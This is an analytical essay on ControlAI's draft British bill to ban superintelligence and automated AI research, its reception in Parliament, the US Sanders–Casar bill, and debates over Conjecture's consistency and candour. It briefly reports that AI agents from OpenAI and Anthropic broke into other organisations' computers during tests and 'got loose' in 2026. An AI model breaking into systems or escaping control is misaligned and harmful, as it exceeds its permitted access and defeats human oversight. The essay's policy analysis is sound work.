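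The draft treats deliberately improving such a skill more seriously, as helping to develop superintelligence. A security firm might train an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses it finds. The same AI could also break into networks without consent. The draft says that good intentions are no defence, so the firm's directors could apparently face life imprisonment for defensive work. ControlAI presumably did not intend this, and an exemption for authorised testing would fix it.

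The ban on accelerants corresponds to the first condition of *A Narrow Path*, that AI must not improve AI. Under the bill, a system has too much autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could legally read a plan for ten experiments on a new training method and then ask an AI to run them. It would be illegal for the AI to read the results, devise the next ten experiments and run them overnight without a person's approval.

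The draft is looser here than the plan Miotti described in 2024. He said the plan would forbid GPT-4 from giving considerable help in building GPT-5, whereas the draft would allow such help if people approved each stage. The draft is stricter about chip design. Miotti had said the plan's restriction would still allow people to use AI to design computer chips, but the draft bans autonomous design of chips intended mainly for AI.

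A company might satisfy the rule by having an engineer click "approve" 200 times a day. The draft disregards perfunctory human involvement when it defines the four skills, but it has no equivalent provision for research. That gap is especially bad because developers would have the most to gain from automating research.

### Penalties and powers

Under the bill, an individual who deliberately or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. The same penalty would apply to automating AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each further day it carried on. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and equipment involved,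 and normally order their destruction.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system they found there. They could forbid the developer to watch or record the test, which makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train the system to pass. If a system approached a dangerous level in one of the four skills, ministers could order the company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. This power would matter most in an emergency. It would depend heavily on one minister's judgement, although renewing the order would require a review and a statement to Parliament.

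The draft still has minor errors of the kind parliamentary clerks routinely correct. For example, the provision that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers a minister's duty to review those precautions.

### Beyond British territory

The bill's offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. They would probably cover a team in London that trained its model in an American data centre, but they would not cover a team in California that used American computers. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and most of the companies closest to it are American, so a British ban would do little to achieve that without the bill's last main part.

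The bill would require the government to "seek to secure" an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Ministers would have to hold at least one high-level international meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations. They would also have to prepare and rehearse plans for a superintelligence built at home or abroad.

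The draft bill requires the government to seek an agreement but not to reach one, so a government that disliked the idea could hold the meetings and achieve nothing. Britain must talk to the other members of the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The minister chooses which other governments to include, so the draft doesn't require talks with China.

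### What happened in Parliament

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later ControlAI published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, from more than 70 MPs and peers. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of at least four parties, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026).

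The government had already refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. A backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. MPs often introduce one to draw attention to a subject. Sobel wrote that his would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

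The Commons listed the second reading of Sobel's bill, a bill's first full debate, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear what happened to the bill that day, but MPs almost certainly did not debate it, because the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate six days later that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

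Many backbench bills stall on a Friday. Debate on the bills at the top of the list uses up the time, and a clerk then reads out the titles of the rest. If any MP calls out "Object", the bill goes no further that day and gets a new date. Westminster Brief's *Business without debate* shows objections stopping a series of bills, including ones on climate, voting reform and the Bank of England. An objection may also have stopped Sobel's bill, or he may have postponed it.

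Burnham came much closer to the letter's second request. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's G20 year, as reported in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four proposed guardrails:

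- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these prohibits building anything. A developer could follow all four and keep working towards superintelligence until its own staff or the outside experts found a problem. This is close to the approach ControlAI had campaigned against at Bletchley three years earlier. Even so, the government's tone had changed a good deal in a year. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister telling the Lords in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, and that existing rules already covered AI.

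### The Sanders–Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026. Like the British bill, it would ban superintelligence permanently, restrict systems that could help create it and push for international agreements. But it defines superintelligence partly by ability, as AI that surpasses humans in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity, and it would immediately stop much more work. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train or modify any system above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had rules in place. The data centre with 100,000 chips that would reach Aguirre's limit in nine and a half months would reach this one in about three days.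 Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls a "corporate death penalty". Both versions went to committees. President Trump opposes such limits, and unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to try again in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

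### How much was ControlAI's doing

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears of AI escaping human control, as did the campaigners. Sobel called the events "an early warning shot", and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another.

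The campaign in Parliament was well advanced before this. In December 2025, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour website LabourList, called for a law against pursuing superintelligence. The same month Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Lords held two debates within a month at the start of 2026. In a speech that January, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*, a peer asked for a ban in Britain and an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, the two main aims of the later bill. By May ControlAI had its amendment, its draft bill and 125 supporters.

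ControlAI claims to have "sparked" the two Lords debates. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim has some independent support. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI at the start of her speech on 29 January. She signed the letter to Burnham eight months later.

The incidents do not seem to have brought ControlAI many new British supporters. It had 125 on 5 May, and Sobel still gave the total as "over 125" in September, though the group may have been slow to update its count. But lawmakers did become willing to ask for more in public. By May, 93 members of the two houses had backed binding regulation, and in September more than 70 backed a ban. Some of them might have done so anyway, since ControlAI planned to introduce the bill whatever happened that summer, but a ban was surely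 easier to support once the threat had caused damage. By 30 July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, was describing a growing movement among London politicians, led through ControlAI by the Labour peer Luciana Berger.

Burnham's change of position probably owes less to the campaign. His office attributes it to the AI Security Institute, a government research body, and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. He spoke mainly about AI that improves itself, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months". ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but doesn't say when or under which prime minister. Its supporters had also asked for the G20 presidency to be used exactly as he announced, so they may have influenced how he responded to a danger he learned of from others.

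Sanders and Casar proposed an American ban within weeks of the British one. Their bill has a different definition and structure, which suggests that they did not model it on ControlAI's draft. If frightening events can lead politicians to propose a ban without ControlAI's text, the group deserves less credit for the idea reaching a legislature. But it had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, so the American bill doesn't clearly show what would happen without the group. ControlAI's contribution is easier to identify in Britain. When AI agents got loose in July, a sympathetic MP had a 42-clause bill ready to introduce, and dozens of his colleagues had already heard the argument for it.

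## Whether the research, the business and the campaign are consistent

Leahy, ControlAI's US director, was still running the AI company Conjecture six months before Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill. For three years Conjecture had worked on human-level AI, much of it in secret, and had sold software built on language models. During that time Leahy and Miotti were warning politicians that the AI race could kill everyone. A group can do all of this without being hypocritical, but it needs to justify the combination.

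### A slower path to AGI

In its February 2023 proposal, Conjecture called cognitive emulation, its main research programme, "a slower path to get to AGI", though a much safer one. By that description, the programme was AGI progress. Eight months later, Leahy and Alfour wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), "In a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped."

The best defence of Conjecture's consistency is that somebody had to look for a safer design as long as others were racing to build superintelligence. Conjecture could stop if everyone else did. Similarly, a government can call for disarmament and keep its missiles until its rivals agree.

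AI developers defend themselves in much the same way. Miotti and Alfour had listed among the industry's bad excuses the claim that a careful developer should build AGI before a careless one does. Conjecture's defence is stronger because the company intended to cap its systems' abilities and never tried to train the most powerful model. But this defence depends on the cap, and Conjecture never showed that a large group of fast CoEms would stay within human bounds.

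The campaign also moved to a narrower target. The bill prohibits superintelligence, and a single human-level CoEm is well short of that. Some tension remains, because Conjecture hoped CoEms would help researchers find alignment methods that work for superintelligence, and those methods only matter if someone eventually builds it. *A Narrow Path* allows for this by proposing a 20-year prohibition, whereas the bill has no end date, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

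### Whether a CoEm would be legal

ControlAI's proposals would treat different uses of a CoEm very differently:

| Use | *A Narrow Path* | The British bill |
|---|---|---|
| A small tool, such as one that drafts contracts | Legal if its builders can show its limits | Legal |
| A tool that relies on a large general model | Probably illegal, since nobody can predict all the model's abilities | Legal, though the model's developer may have to take precautions |
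| AI research in which a person approves each stage | Illegal if one trained network considerably improves another | Legal |
| A thousand fast copies doing AI research | Probably illegal | Illegal unless people approve every important stage |

The second row is awkward for Conjecture because the cognitive software it released relied on general models. Conjecture wanted small models for particular jobs, which would be easier to defend, but by the end of 2024 it could not afford to train a model from scratch.

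The last row affects the purpose of the programme. Suppose 1,000 CoEms work in 100 teams, and each thinks 100 times as fast as a person. A stage of research that would take people a month of continuous work would take a CoEm team about seven hours. Together, the 100 teams would reach more than 300 stages a day, and under the bill a person would have to approve every one. Supervisors would slow the work down enormously if they read the plans properly, and approving plans without reading them would defeat the point of the rule.

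So ControlAI's rules would restrict CoEms in research, where Conjecture most wanted them, but not in office work. This is less inconsistent than it looks. Conjecture needed fast research because it expected someone to build AGI within years. If a ban held for two decades, slow and carefully supervised research might be enough.

### Profit and the race

Conjecture objected to building superintelligence, but not to companies making money. In their 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour blamed recommendation algorithms and cheap AI-generated content for what they called "algorithmic cancer". They complained that companies profit from it while everyone else puts up with worse search results and addictive social media, much as a chemical company profits from polluting a river. They also criticised technology companies for helping to defeat SB-1047, a Californian bill that, by their account, would have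 made developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage.

Their remedy was software simple enough for a court to find out who was responsible for any harm. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, investigators could find the line and the managers who approved it. If a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame "The Algorithm". On this view, a company may seek profit as long as it answers for the harm it does, and readable cognitive software would make it easier to hold the company responsible.

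This is a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy than to the worry about the race. Omega, a group of anonymous critics, argued in 2023 that a successful product built on language models would attract investment to the whole field, whatever its maker intended. Conjecture turned out to be too small to have much effect, but it had planned to grow, and Leahy once hoped to spend a billion dollars within five years.

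### Buying from the companies it opposed

Tactics ran on the large developers' models, so some of its customers' money would have gone to those developers. If 1,000 customers each used £30 worth of these models a month, the developers would receive £360,000 a year. That is trivial for companies that build data centres, and Conjecture would have gained little by refusing to use the models. Researchers who want to control language models also need some to work on.

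Profit is a doubtful explanation for the combination. A ban on unbounded AI would have hurt the rivals of a company that sold bounded AI, but *A Narrow Path* might also have taken away the general models that Tactics ran on. By the time the bill reached Parliament, Leahy had announced that the Conjecture chapter was ending, which makes a profit motive even less plausible.

Depending on suppliers' language models weakened the technical case more. Conjecture wanted builders to predict a system's limits, but a supplier can replace one model with another, and a developer's tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

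### Open beliefs and secret methods

Conjecture wanted AI companies to publish their safety plans. It organised public debates between researchers and sometimes refused to debate people who would not speak on the record. But it told the public almost nothing about how it would build a CoEm.

The two policies are consistent if people owe the public honesty about their beliefs but not disclosure of their technical methods. A nuclear physicist can campaign openly for disarmament and still keep a bomb design secret. Conjecture also published its rules for keeping secrets, so outsiders knew it was withholding information. In *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the attack on lying, Alfour defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By that definition, an openly declared secret is usually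 not a lie, because it leaves people ignorant without making them more wrong.

But secrecy also protects weak research from criticism, and readers of the 2023 proposal could not tell whether Conjecture was hiding a dangerous method or had no method. Omega suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers. The company's executives described their 2022 discussions with grant advisers as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. Those discussions were months before Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, so they could not have shown whether the new plan worked.

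### Leahy's record on releasing models

Conjecture's secrecy was a sharp change for Leahy, who had changed his mind about it before. In June 2019, while still an undergraduate, he announced that he had replicated GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI had not yet released. According to Omega, his model had the same 1.5 billion parameters but performed worse than even OpenAI's smallest version. Leahy later admitted that his evaluation code was faulty and that he had mixed training data with test data. He had also tested the model only halfway through its training.

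He planned to publish the model, but others persuaded him to wait. In July he released smaller models and his training code. He published the largest model on 13 November, a week after OpenAI released its own.

In June 2021, while at EleutherAI, Leahy defended publishing large models, arguing that alignment researchers needed something realistic to study. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B the following February and still hoped to match the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Several people, including Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had warned Leahy privately that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Five months after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, Conjecture adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company.

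Leahy's reasons were more consistent than the sequence suggests. The founders had a bad experience of openness at EleutherAI, but they also had a technical reason. Conjecture's executives pointed out that the earlier releases were small models from before "Chinchilla", a 2022 DeepMind study showing that a small model can be much stronger if it trains on more data. EleutherAI's models were also weaker than ones that companies already had. When GPT-NeoX-20B was released, it had about a ninth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, which was nearly two years old. A person could consistently publish work that lags behind the leading companies while withholding anything that might help them advance.

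The training code from 2019 fits that rule less well. Someone with a lot of computing power and little engineering skill could have used it to train a better model than Leahy's before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

EleutherAI's openness had mixed results. Academic laboratories used its GPT-J model for safety research. But according to Omega, Emad Mostaque also recruited much of the first team for his company Stability AI from EleutherAI's Discord server. Stability AI raised $100 million and presented itself as an AGI developer, so Leahy had unintentionally helped bring another company into the race. By 2024 Miotti was warning that governments would struggle to control dangerous AI once developers had published its parameters.

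Omega found Leahy's arguments for release plausible but doubted that his new policy would last. In December 2024 Conjecture was still keeping some of its tools and results private.

### Charges of misrepresentation

The most personal criticism of Conjecture was that it told different audiences different things. Omega wrote that Leahy tended to tell people whatever they would find most compelling. They claimed that Conjecture had stressed products to investors and safety research to effective altruists, and had overstated its standing among safety researchers when dealing with governments. Omega's sources asked for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check these claims. But Marius, who defended the company, had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction.

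Conjecture's executives replied that Omega had hidden so much detail about private conversations that nobody could respond. They also thought a disagreement about strategy was turning into an attack on their reputation. Conjecture had criticised safety researchers around San Francisco for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and had accused the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of making GPT-4 look safer than it was by testing it. Omega denied that any of this criticism had influenced them.

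Some later accusations came from people who identified themselves. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a published conversation between Oliver Habryka of LessWrong and OliviaJ, reproduces most of an email Habryka sent in April 2023. He wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund, where he helped assess grants, had refused to fund EleutherAI because its work seemed mostly to make AI more capable. The fund had offered to consider alignment research by the same people. According to Habryka, Leahy then told others that a different funder, Open Philanthropy, had refused because it had no interest in early-stage alignment research, although Open Philanthropy had never assessed the application.

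Habryka also wrote that Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, because public criticism made diplomacy with OpenAI harder. If this is accurate, Alfour did something very close to what he condemned later that year. Habryka called none of his examples "super bad". OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different story from the company about the comments. She still thought Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people, and she found it less cooperative than other safety groups. She added that its leaders had given her plenty of room to raise her concerns before she left.

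Habryka also relayed a second-hand story about someone asking a senior person at Conjecture how the company would make money. The senior person reportedly said there was no plan, because AGI was so close that everyone would be dead, or the investors would have stopped caring, before anyone noticed. The person who reported this suspected that it was untrue, since Conjecture did have a product. The story also conflicts with Omega's claim that the company oversold its products, unless Conjecture was telling each side something different, which a second-hand story can't establish.

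### The dispute over candour

These accusations are part of a larger argument that Leahy and Alfour started in October 2023. They had met many people in AI safety who privately wanted AGI progress to stop but thought it politically impossible. These people publicly supported milder policies because they might lose influence if they took a more extreme position. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

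They also said it did practical harm. When they asked politicians for a halt, they often heard that most safety experts disagreed. They blamed experts who wanted a halt but said so less loudly than they praised responsible scaling policies, and they singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". They wanted organisations such as ARC and Open Philanthropy to say openly that AGI progress should stop, which would make it easier for others to say the same.

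Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he thought this would have serious downsides and would need clearer evidence of danger. A colleague objected that nobody should accuse a person of bad faith without very strong evidence, because the accusation makes further discussion almost impossible.

Other critics doubted that the hidden consensus existed. One researcher who replied to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought that scaling policies could reduce the risk to below 5 per cent if a regulator enforced them well. They also distinguished between pausing the training of larger models and stopping all progress, including in chips. If chips keep improving during a pause in training, developers may leap ahead suddenly when it ends. An expert who believes this has a real reason not to call for a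 simple pause. Another respondent would gladly press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but did not think everyone had to say so in public.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Daniel told Leahy and Alfour that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. This is a good test, and ControlAI passes it. The statement it gave British lawmakers to sign was much milder than a ban, but the group said openly that it wanted to prohibit superintelligence.

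Leahy and Alfour's claims about the habit itself are better supported. Eli Tyre, who had spoken to many people in AI policy while assessing grants, thought they often warned about AI-designed biological weapons when they were more worried about AI taking over. He did not call this lying unless they misled someone who asked directly, but it troubled him that the people best placed to warn governments were holding back. He also reported that they were cautious partly because officials may dismiss a policy that inexperienced campaigners have presented badly, even when a better-prepared group proposes it later.

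Commenters discussed whether Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had been candid about AGI risk in the US Senate. A senator had mentioned catastrophic predictions and asked what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Two witnesses played down such predictions, then Matheny said "I don't know" and turned to regulation. One commenter thought this answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Another at first thought the question was mainly about timing, but after reading a fuller account agreed that Matheny seemed to have avoided discussing the risk.

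Alfour conceded in *On Lies and Liars* that the earlier post lacked nuance. He accepted that people may lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, or to strangers who pry into their private lives. But he would also call someone a liar for missing four deadlines and then confidently promising to meet a fifth, and he thought that honest people can spread lies by repeating their group's well-rehearsed arguments. This use of "lie" and "liar" is so far from the ordinary meaning that it was bound to start a quarrel. Alfour had a good case for more candour, and he could have made it with the word "misleading", which doesn't accuse people of deliberate deceit.

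Leahy and Alfour were also slow to meet their own standard of speaking openly. In October 2023 ControlAI was driving a truck around Parliament Square that displayed a slogan against responsible scaling and a video of Christiano estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. ControlAI's website did not say who ran the campaign. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, asked Leahy and Alfour to state any connection. The site later named Miotti as director and added that he also worked at Conjecture. Another reader defended anonymous campaigning because it protects people from unfair retaliation. It often does, but Leahy and Alfour had just told everyone else to speak openly and accept the personal consequences.

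*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urges people who joined AI companies to make them safer, and who would prefer a ban on AGI, to say so publicly. ControlAI's later work offers some evidence that candour does less harm than many feared, since its staff told lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction and more than 120 still signed its statement.

### When research and campaigning help each other

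Even if the activities are compatible, Conjecture's leaders had to divide limited time and money among them. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show when it makes sense to pursue a mix of them. Let *p* be the chance that cognitive emulation can work at all, and *F* the chance that, if it can, someone finishes it before AGI arrives. The chance of success is then *p* × *F*.

| | *F* | Success if *p* = 0.2 | Success if *p* = 0.4 |
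|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.05 | 1% | 2% |
| Ban | 0.6 | 12% | 24% |

Without a ban, research that doubles *p* raises the chance of success by one percentage point, while a ban raises it by 11. A campaign with a chance *c* of winning the ban adds 11 × *c* points, so it helps more than the research if *c* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

This threshold equals *F* without a ban divided by the amount the ban adds to *F* (0.05 ÷ 0.55). It does not depend on *p*, so people who disagree about whether cognitive emulation is a good idea can still agree on whether to campaign. Timing matters much more. If researchers had a 30 per cent chance of finishing before AGI anyway, even a campaign certain to win would help no more than doubling *p*.

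Because *p* and *F* multiply, dividing effort between research and campaigning can work better than putting it all into one. Suppose the group could double *p* by devoting all its effort to research, or gain a 20 per cent chance of a ban by devoting it all to the campaign, and that partial effort brings proportional results. Research alone would give a 2 per cent chance of success, and campaigning alone 3.2 per cent. Putting a quarter of the effort into research and the rest into the campaign would give a slightly better chance, 3.3 per cent.

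The business is consistent with the research and the campaign if its profits pay for the research and it does not harm the campaign. If selling AI made the group less credible and cut the chance of a ban from 20 to 15 per cent, the profits would have to raise *p* from 20 to about 24 per cent to make up for the loss.

If the ban's rules made CoEms so hard to build that *F* rose only to 0.15, the campaign would need a 50 per cent chance of winning to beat doubling *p*. The ban in the model also has to stop AGI everywhere, because a British law would barely change *F* while American and Chinese companies carried on.

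However, in the model, a ban is useful only if it gives cognitive emulation time to succeed. A ban might also give other alignment research time, or postpone a disaster, and either would strengthen the case for campaigning. These other benefits matter more now that Conjecture's work appears to have ended. If nobody else takes up cognitive emulation, its chance of success is zero with or without a ban, and the case for campaigning depends on other benefits.
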